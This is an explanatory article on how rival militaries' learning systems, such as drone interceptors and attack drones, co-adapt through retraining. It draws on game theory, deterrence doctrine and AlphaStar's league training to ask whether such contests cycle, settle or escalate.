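# Mutual retraining of opposing military AI systems: strategy cycles, capability racing and deterrence

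## Background: learning systems that train against each other, and what deterrence asks of them

Mutual retraining occurs when two rival armed forces each update their learning systems in response to the other's. A learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples or practice, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. It may steer a drone, pick out targets in a video feed or choose how to jam a radar. Retraining means updating such a system on new data and fielding the new version. When each side adapts to the other in this way, researchers call it co-adaptation and biologists call it co-evolution.

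Suppose a defender protects a city with small interceptor drones that chase attack drones and ram them. The attack drones fly straight, and the defender trains the interceptors on recorded chases until they hit most of their targets. The attacker studies the losses and trains its drones to swerve when something closes in from behind, and interceptions drop. The defender collects video of the failed chases, trains a second version and sends it to the units. A few weeks later, the attacker collects new data and updates its drones too. Each side trains its new version on data about the other side's last one.

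The case is simplified, but parts of it are ordinary practice in Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found companies there training small models on small datasets so they could retrain them quickly. It also found that target-recognition software needs a steady supply of fresh data because the enemy keeps improving its evasion.

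### Three kinds of change

People who speak of weapons that learn may mean any of three things. In online learning, a system changes its own behaviour while in use, with no engineer involved. In periodic retraining, engineers gather data, train a new version and deploy it, and that version stays fixed until the next update. In redesign, engineers change the machine, for example by giving it a faster engine or a different sensor, and the machine need not learn anything. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) separates online learning from periodic retraining and points out that a system can change after deployment under either one, so its owner has to keep monitoring and retesting it.

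Most of the public evidence concerns periodic retraining and redesign. Engineers developed the jet-powered drones that Russia sent against Ukraine's interceptors in 2026, which *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) described as a threat to the cheap layer of Ukraine's air defence. Engineers also developed the faster interceptors that, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026), manufacturers were racing to build.

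Systems that learn while in use are harder to find. In electronic warfare, the contest of radars and jammers, the U.S. Air Force has an organisation that studies intelligence on hostile emitters and reprograms its aircraft's equipment to match. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, argued that this process was too slow and that reprogramming should take seconds to minutes. They treated equipment that learns and adapts in flight as a goal the Air Force had not yet reached.

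The distinction matters in practice because when a version stays fixed for a month, its owner can test it, an enemy can study it, and one side could in principle tell the other something true about it. All three are much harder when a system changes during the mission.

### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A trained system's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to turn observations into actions. Retraining replaces one policy with another. A version of the drone case with a single choice for each side shows how this affects a contest. Attack drones come in either low or high, and the defender must station its interceptors low or high before it knows which. The defender stops the drones if the heights match, and otherwise they get through. This is a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

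If the attacker flies low 70 percent of the time, the defender should always guard low, which will stop 70 percent of the drones. This is the defender's best response, the policy that does best against a given opponent. But the attacker's best response to a defender who always guards low is to always fly high. The defender should then guard high, the attacker should go back to flying low, and the cycle repeats. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random with equal odds. Half the drones then get through, and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. A set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' is called a Nash equilibrium (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*).

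Exploitability measures how far a policy is from that kind of safety, by how much it loses against an opponent trained specially to beat it. The attacker who flies low 70 percent of the time gets only 30 percent of its drones past such an opponent, compared with 50 percent at the equilibrium, so its exploitability is 20 percentage points. In a game this small, anyone can work out the best response by hand. In complex games, as Zhang and colleagues note, computing an equilibrium is generally intractable. Testers usually have to estimate exploitability by training an adversary and seeing how much it wins, so a low figure may only mean that the adversary was weak.

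Versions of a system cannot always be ranked from weakest to strongest. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but rock beats scissors. In such non-transitive contests, beating the opponent's latest version is weak evidence of how the winner would do against an older one.

Much of what researchers know about such contests comes from self-play, in which they train a system against copies of itself. Plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), on a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, describes agents that improve against their current selves but forget how to beat earlier ones. It presents a "league" of varied opponents as the remedy, with some used only to expose weaknesses.

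Competition between two armed forces differs from laboratory self-play, in which one developer runs both sides and can rerun any match. Rival forces have no copies of each other's systems, and their machines, data and budgets may be quite different. A chase between an interceptor and an attack drone is close to zero-sum, but two states can both prefer peace to war. Results about zero-sum games therefore apply far more directly to the machines than to the governments that own them.

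### Three courses, and a test that tells them apart

Co-adaptation can follow three courses. The two sides may circle, dropping old strategies and later rediscovering them, so that neither gets better overall. They may improve for a time and then slow down as good ideas run out. Or they may go on improving with no end in sight. (One side may also simply win, which stops the process.)

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes circling between simulated attackers and defenders. When the attackers favoured flanking, the defenders learned to spread out. This made it worthwhile for the attackers to advance in tandem, so the defenders had to learn to concentrate. The defenders' survival time rose and fell as the two sides took turns adapting. When the experimenters stopped one side from adapting, the other side's development soon stalled. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey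 Intelligence* (2013) found both arms races and chases that moved from one behaviour to another without escalating, within one simulated world of digital predators and prey.

A score that goes up and down does not show which course a contest is on. Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain why in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, a study of simulated predator and prey robots. A steady score can mean that both sides have stopped improving, or that both are improving at the same rate. A rising score can mean that one side got better or that the other got worse. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Likewise, a commander who sees the interception rate hold at 60 percent all year cannot tell from that rate whether both sides have improved or neither has.

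A cross-version test avoids this problem by matching each version of one side against earlier and later versions of the other. The tables below use invented numbers. I1 to I4 are successive interceptors, and A1 to A4 are successive attack drones. Each interceptor trained against the attack drone with the same number. Each entry is the percentage of attack drones that the interceptor stopped.

Circling without progress:

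| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 60 | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| I2 | 35 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| I3 | 60 | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| I4 | 35 | 60 | 35 | 60 |

Progress that slows:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 60 | 45 | 38 | 35 |
| I2 | 75 | 60 | 53 | 50 |
| I3 | 82 | 67 | 60 | 57 |
| I4 | 85 | 70 | 63 | 60 |

Progress that has not slowed:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
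| I1 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| I2 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| I3 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| I4 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

All three tables show 60 along the diagonal, where each interceptor meets the attack drone of its own time, so a force that tracked only current results could not tell them apart. The difference appears in the columns, such as the one for A4. In the circling table, successive interceptors score 35, 60, 35 and 60 against A4, because I3 repeats I1. Where progress slows, the scores rise from 35 to 50, 57 and 60, in steps of 15, 7 and 3 points. In the last table, every step is 10 points. A finite table can show that the gains have not shrunk yet, but not that progress will never end. Scores against old opponents also stop being informative once they approach 100.

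Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress: local (against current opponents), historical (against past ones) and global (against opponents a system has never faced). Historical progress is easy to mistake for global progress. In earlier work they describe, robots that evolved against an archive of all past champions got steadily better at beating the archive, yet ended up weaker than robots that had evolved without one.

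Their own experiment ran for 150,000 generations, with populations of 80 predators and 80 prey. The two sides took turns evolving against fixed opponents, which is closer to periodic retraining than to learning in use. With an ordinary algorithm, they found neither historical nor global progress. Their improved algorithm evolved a few robots against ten selected opponents, then tested them against all 80 and discarded those that had improved against the ten but got worse against the rest. With it, last-generation predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000.

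Measurable global progress continued until generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey. Progress therefore seems to slow rather than continue without end, although with only five repetitions the statistics could have missed small late gains. The comparison also shows that the course of the contest depends on the training method, since a different method turned stagnation into long progress with the same robots and task.

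An armed force would struggle to run this test in full, because it would need working copies of the enemy's past versions. Captured hardware only partly meets this need. CSIS reports that an opponent can copy a drone's design within weeks, but that Ukraine encrypts the onboard software to make it hard to reverse engineer. A force can test its own old and new versions against recordings or imitations of the enemy, but the results will only be as reliable as those substitutes. Real contests may also combine cycles with steady progress, with old flight paths coming back into use while cameras and engines keep improving.

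### What deterrence asks of a threat

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from doing something, above all from attacking. Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2021) describes two ways to do this. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for instance by placing enough forces in its path to defeat it. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties afterwards, such as sanctions or nuclear escalation, whether or not the attack succeeds. Mazarr notes that most classic studies consider denial more reliable, since an attacker may convince itself that the defender will be unwilling to carry out a punishment. Retraining can affect either form of deterrence. In the drone case, the interceptors deter by denial, while long-range attack drones that a state keeps back for retaliation would deter by punishment.

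Both work through the attacker's beliefs. The UK government's *JDN 1/19* (2019), a military doctrine note on deterrence, expresses this as a comparison. An adversary holds back when

*perceived benefit of acting − perceived cost of acting < perceived benefit of restraint − perceived cost of restraint.*

Military doctrine usually adds that a threat needs capability, credibility and communication. In the U.S. Air Force's *Deterrence* (2020), capability is having the means to influence the adversary's behaviour, credibility is keeping it believable that one may use them, and communication is getting the intended message to the intended audience. Weapons tests and exercises can convey that message, as can words. The UK government names the same three and bases them on a fourth, comprehension, which means understanding how the adversary sees things. Its example of failed deterrence is the Falklands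 in 1982, when Britain was able to retake the islands but Argentina's ruling junta believed neither that it could nor that it would try.

Freedman (2021) writes in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* that deterrence works best when red lines are clear and long-standing and the capabilities behind them are known. It works less well as uncertainties multiply, including uncertainty about what difference a response would make. A force that retrains every few weeks may have capabilities that its opponent does not know about and that it has not fully measured itself. But Mazarr stresses that the local balance of forces often fails to explain whether deterrence holds. A defender can deter an attack without being sure to win, so long as it rules out a quick and easy victory. Doubt about next month's interceptors might therefore matter a good deal or hardly at all. How constant change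 affects deterrence is one of the two questions to settle.

The other question is whether mutual retraining drives an endless race, and the answer depends on which of the three courses it takes. If progress slows, there is less reason for each further update, and the two sides may reach a point where they can safely stop. If progress does not slow, falling behind becomes more dangerous with every version. If the two sides circle, neither gets any better, but a side that stops updating loses to the next counter-move, so both could keep paying for new versions indefinitely.

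## What the mathematics says: when mutual learning circles and when it settles

Whether two learners circle or settle depends on the game and on how each updates its strategy. Rock-paper-scissors can be worked through by hand and shows most of the behaviour that mathematicians have proved for larger games. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The only equilibrium is for both sides to play each option a third of the time.

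### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

Suppose Blue and Red are playing rock-paper-scissors and take turns switching to the best response to the other's current move. Blue starts with rock, so Red switches to paper. Blue then switches to scissors, Red to rock, Blue to paper and Red to scissors. Blue's best response is now rock again, so the same six moves repeat forever. Each update beats the opponent it was made for but would lose to the version it replaced. For example, Blue's scissors beat Red's paper but would lose to Blue's earlier rock.

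Gradual learning removes the jumps but not the circling. The standard model is the replicator dynamics, which biologists use for natural selection. An option's share grows when it earns more than the side's average and shrinks when it earns less:

*dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)*

Here *xᵢ* is the probability of option *i*, *vᵢ* is what that option would earn against the opponent's current mixture, and *v̄* is the side's average payoff. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, rock earns 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. A side that plays each option a third of the time averages 0, so its probability of playing paper rises at 1/3 × 0.25, or about 0.083 per unit of time, and its probability of playing scissors falls at the same rate.

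Under the replicator dynamics, the product of all six probabilities, three from each side, never changes. Dividing the equation by *xᵢ* shows that the logarithm of *xᵢ* grows at the rate *vᵢ − v̄*. In rock-paper-scissors the three *vᵢ* sum to zero, so the logarithm of one side's product changes at the rate −3*v̄*. The opponent's average payoff is −*v̄*, so the logarithm of its product changes at the rate +3*v̄*, and the two cancel.

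At equilibrium, the product of the two sides' six probabilities is (1/3)⁶, or about 1,372 millionths. If both sides start with 50 percent rock and 25 percent each of paper and scissors, the product is about 977 millionths and stays there, so they can never reach equilibrium. They orbit it instead, with paper rising to a peak of 50 percent, then scissors, then rock again.

Armed forces update in discrete steps, which makes the cycling worse. The usual stepwise rule, multiplicative weights, multiplies each probability by *e* to the power *ηvᵢ* and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The learning rate *η* sets the step size, and as it shrinks the rule approaches the replicator dynamics. The table shows the result for *η* = 1 when both sides update at the same time from the starting point above. Both sides hold identical mixtures throughout, and each row after the first shows a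 step at which one option's probability peaks.

| Updates made | Rock (%) | Paper (%) | Scissors (%) | Product of all six probabilities (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 977 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 60.7 | 18.2 | 542 |
| 9 | 14.2 | 10.3 | 75.5 | 122 |
| 14 | 86.9 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 14 |

The peaks grow from 50 percent to 61, 76 and then 87 percent, so play spirals outward. The rescaling slightly reduces the product at every step because an average of exponentials exceeds the exponential of the average.

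The same drift occurs well beyond this example. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes multiplicative weights moving to the edge of the strategy space, where some options are almost never chosen, and fluctuating erratically there, even when the equilibrium uses every option. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that a randomised version of the rule also ends up at the edge in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game.

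But the details of timing matter a lot. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, note that a related stepwise rule goes back to orbiting if the two sides alternate their updates. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three stepwise rules that all approach the replicator dynamics as the steps shrink, and found drastic differences in their behavior even in symmetric games with two options. So knowing that two forces retrain against each other is not enough to determine whether their strategies will orbit or spiral.

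### Why averages can settle when play does not

The orbit in rock-paper-scissors is a case of a general theorem in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017). The theorem covers a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each side keeps a running total of what every option would have earned so far, then plays the mixture that maximises this total minus a penalty. The penalty usually discourages putting all the probability on one option, and the two sides may use different penalties. The replicator dynamics belong to this family.

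The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, in which both sides play every option with positive probability, and it requires learning to be continuous in time. Under these conditions, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often, which is called Poincaré recurrence.

The proof tracks the differences between the running totals. A set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves through the space of these differences, so it cannot shrink to a single point. A conserved quantity, like the product above, keeps the differences from growing without limit. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that a motion with both properties must return close to its starting point.

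Mutual learning that does not settle need not follow a regular loop or return soon to where it started. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos cite a proof that replicator learning can be chaotic even in two-player rock-paper-scissors. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, simulated 64 players on a grid, each competing with its neighbours, and saw the starting pattern approximately reappear after 6,226 time steps. An observer with a shorter record could easily have concluded that the pattern never repeats.

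The result depends on the condition about the equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that if the equilibrium leaves some options out, learners gradually drop those options and circle among the rest. Learners settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, meaning each side has one fixed option. An interceptor that handled low and high attackers equally well would end the cycle in the guessing game, because the defender would no longer have a reason to guess. Flokas and colleagues extended recurrence to players who adjust the parameters of a function, much as engineers train a neural network. They also found that such players can get stuck at points that are not solutions to the underlying game.

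The two sides' strategies behave better when averaged over time. A side's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by always playing the single option that was best in hindsight. Under these rules, regret is at most a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the opponent does. Suppose both sides' regret has fallen to *ε* and Blue's average payoff is *u*. Then no single option would have earned Blue more than *u* + *ε* against Red's average mixture, and no single option for Red would have held Blue below *u* − *ε* against Blue's average mixture. Each average is therefore within 2*ε* of being unexploitable, and *ε* shrinks towards zero.

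But each side fields today's mixture rather than its average, and an opponent who knows that today's mixture is half rock can win with paper. To field the average, a force would have to keep all its old versions and draw one at random for each engagement. The guarantee also doesn't cover daily play. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) points to systems whose averages converge strongly while their day-to-day behaviour is periodic, chaotic or even divergent.

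Even the convergence of average strategies depends on the game staying the same. Fiez and colleagues studied zero-sum games whose payoffs change on a repeating schedule while the equilibrium stays fixed. Play still returned near its starting point, but average strategies could fail to converge to the equilibrium.

The counterexample is Matching Pennies, the same game as the low-or-high drone game, with all payoffs multiplied by a factor that varies over time. The factor makes the two sides move through some parts of their loop more slowly than others, so their average strategies are skewed towards the parts where they spend more time. Average payoffs still converge to the average that equilibrium play would earn over the schedule. An analyst who pooled a year of enemy flights to estimate the enemy's long-run mixture of low and high flights could therefore get the mixture wrong even if their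 estimate of average losses was right.

### Cycles and progress in the same game

Rock-paper-scissors has no better or worse players, only different ones. Most contests have both, and Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate them. They started from a game that is nothing but cycle. In their disc game, each player is a point inside a circle. When *v* = (*v₁*, *v₂*) meets *w* = (*w₁*, *w₂*), the score for *v* is

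*v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.*

The payoff to point *v* against point *w* is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from *v* to *w*. Three points spaced evenly around the circle form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and the centre ties with every point.

If strategies are drawn from a circle of radius 1 and a developer trains each version to beat the last, the best response to (1, 0) is (0, −1), which wins by 1, the largest possible margin. The next two best responses are (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and each also beats its predecessor by 1. A developer who tested each version only against the previous one would see three wins in a row by the largest possible margin. But the third version ties with the first, and the fourth loses to the first by 1. The next update returns the developer to (1, 0).

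Transitive games are the opposite extreme. Every player has a rating, and the score is the difference between the two players' ratings, so a player that can beat a stronger opponent than it could before has improved. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of the kind they consider is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

In an example with three imaginary drone designs, A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Each design's rating is its average margin against all three, including a tie with itself, which gives 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. On ratings alone, A would beat B by 1, B would beat C by 1, and A would beat C by 2. The remaining margins form a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3, which is enough for C to beat A despite having the lowest rating.

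A win over the enemy's latest version is weak evidence of progress because it can come from either part. Self-play relies on such wins adding up to general improvement. A wider set of tests helps, but it can still mislead if it is incomplete. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would discard rock as useless, and would then have nothing that beats scissors.

The split assumes a symmetric game, in which both sides choose from the same pool of players. An interceptor and an attack drone are not interchangeable, so a contest between them doesn't fit that assumption. One solution is to treat a whole arsenal as the player, have it attack once and defend once, and add up the scores.

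### Layers of skill

The balance between cycling and progress may change as players improve. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy share a shape. The shape comes from stacking all strategies by skill, with the width of each layer showing how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The stack is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again towards the top, where skill matters more than style. If this is right, learners who start in the middle can circle for a long time, while those who get high enough should mostly improve.

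The best-known result in "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" concerns strategies of middling skill. The paper proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with 302 digits. In the proof, each player places stones to spell out an identity number in binary while either side can still win. Each then reads the other's number, looks up in a table who is supposed to win, and plays on to produce that result. The table can assign wins in any pattern, including a cycle through every identity number. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 binary digits. Tic-tac-toe leaves room for 5.58 binary digits, enough for 47 strategies, and ten minutes of StarCraft for at least 36,000 digits.

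Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody plays like this. These strategies are weak because they lose on purpose whenever the table requires it. The theorem proves that enormous cycles exist, but not that competent players will encounter them.

The team tested for the spinning-top shape by generating roughly 1,000 programs of varying strength for each of a range of games, and found it in all the games that people actually play. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, then checked for it in more than a billion records of human chess. Cycling was greatest at middling ratings, around 1,300 to 1,700, and declined above them. Most players' ratings also lie in that band, which Sanjaya and colleagues take as a sign that cycles hinder players' improvement. The overlap is consistent with that interpretation but does not prove it.

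It is much less clear that war has this shape. Popular games are a selected sample, because people keep playing the ones that reward practice, and war did not go through that selection. One exception in the study by Czarnecki and colleagues is Colonel Blotto, the most military of its games, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. The number of strategies a Blotto player has to mix keeps growing as play gets stronger. If allocating interceptors among cities resembles Blotto more than Go, higher skill would bring more cycling.

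The layers also suggest a way to reach stronger strategies. A developer stores a fixed number of strategies and adds a new one only if it beats everything in the store, discarding an old one each time. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, in an idealised game with strict layers, this method always reaches the top layer if the store is big enough. When the store holds an entire layer, nothing in that layer can beat all of it, so the next strategy has to come from a higher layer. The store must be as large as the widest layer, unless its best members are already above that layer, in which case it needs to be only as large as the layer they have reached.

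Better players therefore need smaller stores, which may be why a good starting point, such as imitation of human experts, saves so much work later. But nobody can measure the widest layer of a complex game without searching the whole game. In simulations, learning with a small store cycled in every game that has cycles, and above some critical size it reached the best strategies in almost all the real games. No store was large enough in the disc game, which has no layers of increasing skill. AlphaStar's league is based on the same reasoning.

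### Methods that settle

Several methods make learning converge in zero-sum games, and they differ in what each side must know about the other. The oldest is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each side plays the best response to the other's average behaviour so far. If Red has played rock 40 times, paper 30 and scissors 30, then paper would earn Blue 0.1 per round, rock 0 and scissors −0.1, so Blue plays paper. Each new round shifts the average less than the one before, and in zero-sum games the averages approach an equilibrium. Blue needs its own payoffs and an accurate record of Red's past moves, but not Red's software or plans.

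A record of moves is less useful when a best response takes weeks of training against a live opponent. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) deal with that case. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop in which the developer keeps a set of policies, plays them all against each other to fill in a table of results, and solves that table as a small game. The developer then trains one or more new policies from the solution, adds them to the set and starts again.

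In the common version, each new policy is a best response to the table's equilibrium mixture. If the table starts with only rock, the first new policy is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture on average, so the process stops, whereas simple best responses would cycle forever.

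Balduzzi and colleagues found that PSRO methods greatly outperformed self-play in Blotto-style games. An armed force would find PSRO harder to use, because training a best response means playing the opponent thousands of times or more, which requires access to both sides' policies. If the force trained against imitations of the enemy instead, it would reach an equilibrium that may not hold against the real enemy.

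Other methods aim to make the strategies themselves settle, not just their average. Some learners update their strategies using a forecast of the opponent's next move. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves that one such variant of multiplicative weights converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium.

Another way to stop the cycling is to regularise the dynamics, as Google DeepMind did for DeepNash, its program for the board game Stratego. Regularisation penalises each player for deviating from a reference policy. The penalty damps the orbit, so the strategies spiral inward to a point that depends on the reference. The designers then make that point the new reference and repeat the process, and the successive end points move towards an equilibrium of the original game.

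These proofs assume that both players follow the modified rule. A state cannot make its enemy follow it, and an enemy that is currently ahead has little reason to do so.

### Why no method settles every game

All the methods in the last section rely on the game being zero-sum. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, explained why nobody had found a method that works in general. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player adjusts to its own payoffs and to everyone's current strategies, without using the other players' payoffs. This is a natural limit on rivals, who can observe what an opponent does much more easily than why. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium.

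One of their examples has three players with two options each, and each player wants to differ from the next. At equilibrium all three play 50-50. A slight change to only the third player's payoffs can move the equilibrium so that the first player chooses one option 52 percent of the time while the others stay at 50. A rule that finds every equilibrium has to leave the first player at rest there. But the first player cannot see the change in the third player's payoffs, so the rule must also leave it at rest at 52 percent in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50. The same argument applies to the other two players, so nothing pulls any player back towards 50, and the equilibrium is unstable.

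Two-person zero-sum games avoid this problem because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players can also avoid it by experimenting at random and remembering the last two rounds, which lets them find a pure equilibrium where one exists.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction on information. They considered any continuous, deterministic rule that stays at an equilibrium once it reaches one. They counted a rule as converging only if some measure of distance from equilibrium falls at every moment until play reaches equilibrium. They found a two-player game, with three options for each player, in which no such rule converges.

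The equilibria of that game form a closed ring, but the space of all strategies has no hole in it. No learning rule can therefore bring every starting point in that space to the ring, just as nobody can press a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. The game is not zero-sum, so the theorem does not contradict the methods that work in zero-sum games.

Almost all games lack a ring of equilibria, because it requires a rare coincidence of payoffs. For those games, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that does converge, in which the players pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. Computing that equilibrium first is the hard part. The 2022 version of the work also describes a family of games, not a vanishingly rare one, in which no rule converges even to approximate equilibria. An equilibrium counts as approximate there if no player can gain more than about 0.09 by deviating, with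 payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. These results do not cover random rules, which can reach an approximate equilibrium by chance if they run for an exponentially long time.

In ordinary games, the obstacle to convergence may be computation. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) confirmed that convergent rules exist for all games without such coincidences and built two families of them, but showed that computing any step of these rules is intractable unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are false. They conjecture that the same is true of any rule that always converges, and give reasons why the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the question. This weakens the common assumption that experienced rivals will end up at equilibrium simply because one exists.

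### Where the theory stops

Most of the guarantees above require a zero-sum game with fixed rules. War harms both sides, so it is not zero-sum, and changing technology alters its rules.

When a game is not zero-sum, low-regret learning comes with a much weaker guarantee. The players' joint play, averaged over time, approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed option. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of options that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Their recurrence theorem still holds in some games that are not zero-sum, provided that each side's payoffs are a rescaled version of those in a zero-sum game. A contest in which both sides would rather stop than win regardless of the losses does not meet that condition.

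Changing technology is even harder to accommodate. Fiez and colleagues showed that their recurrence result can fail if the payoffs do not repeat or if the equilibrium moves. A faster drone or a new sensor usually causes both, and it may add options the old game lacked. They also review research on games that change more freely. For arbitrary changes, there are algorithms that compete with the equilibrium of the long-run average game. Learners can track a moving equilibrium under some strong conditions, but zero-sum games do not meet them.

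The theorems therefore fit best between hardware changes, when both sides are changing only their software. Measurements are needed to show how long these periods last compared with one full cycle.

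## Experiments in StarCraft and Core War: training against past opponents reduces cycling

The mathematics suggests a practical remedy for cycling, which is to keep old opponents and continue training against them. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, is a large test of that remedy. In StarCraft II, two players each gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the other's buildings. Each player sees only what its own units can see. No army is best against all others, so strategies can form cycles in which, for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained AlphaStar to cope with these cycles.

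### How AlphaStar's league works

AlphaStar's developers first trained a neural network to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. This network played better than 84 percent of ranked players. Every agent in the league began as a copy of it.

Twelve agents then trained at the same time for 44 days. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with different units and buildings. Each race had one main agent, meant to be strong against all opponents, and three exploiters, meant to find weaknesses. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, and the others could play against that copy for the rest of the training. This produced almost 900 players.

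| Role | Number | Opponents | When it stores a copy | When it restarts from the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all stored players (50%), and old main agents it can no longer beat plus old main exploiters (15%) | About twice a day | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions if it is losing badly | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after about a day | Every time it stores a copy |
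| League exploiter | 6 | All stored players | On beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after about half a day | One time in four when it stores a copy |

If an agent chose its stored opponents at random, it would waste most of its games on players it already beats. The league favours hard opponents instead. By default, agent *A* meets stored player *B* with a probability proportional to

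*(1 − P[A beats B])ᵖ,*

where a higher *p* concentrates more of the games on the hardest players. Suppose a main agent beats three stored players in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games. With *p* = 2 the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it spends about 1, 28 and 71 percent of these games on them. A player that it always beats gets no games at all. But the league keeps re-estimating the win rates, so if the agent forgets how to beat an old player, that player comes back into the schedule.

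This rule also stops an agent from ignoring a rare but effective counter-strategy. One bad match-up among hundreds hardly changes an average win rate, so an agent trained to maximize that average could leave the weakness unfixed.

Early in training, a main exploiter loses almost every game and learns little from these losses. If it wins less than 20 percent of the time, it plays half its games against past main agents, mostly ones near its own level.

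The restarts keep the exploiters varied, since an exploiter that never restarted might keep refining the attack it already had. Vinyals and colleagues wanted the exploiters to find specialist attacks quickly, even ones that a good player could easily beat. Google DeepMind compares them to friends who help someone practise by exposing flaws in their play.

### What each part contributed

To find which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained reduced versions of the system on one map, with one race playing against itself. They first varied the opponents, using main agents only. The table gives each version's Elo rating, a measure of strength in which the higher-rated player wins more often as the gap grows. The last column measures forgetting by the win rate against whichever past version the agent beat least often, averaged over training.

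| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent, but on average it won fewer than half its games against the past version it did worst against. Training only against past versions removed most of this forgetting but lowered the agent's rating by up to 376 points. Mixing the two methods produced a strong agent with little forgetting. Plain self-play was rated almost as high as the mixture, so a developer who measured only strength would miss the forgetting.

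Training against past opponents can do more harm than good when training is short. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) studies a card game in which players cannot see each other's hands. It reports that agents trained against their current selves did slightly better than agents trained against stored versions. With one learning method, the first group won 43.5 percent of games against the strongest fixed opponent and the second won 40.6 percent. The paper suggests that old opponents dilute the training signal, although they might improve robustness over a longer run. The test used fixed opponents, so it would not have detected forgetting.

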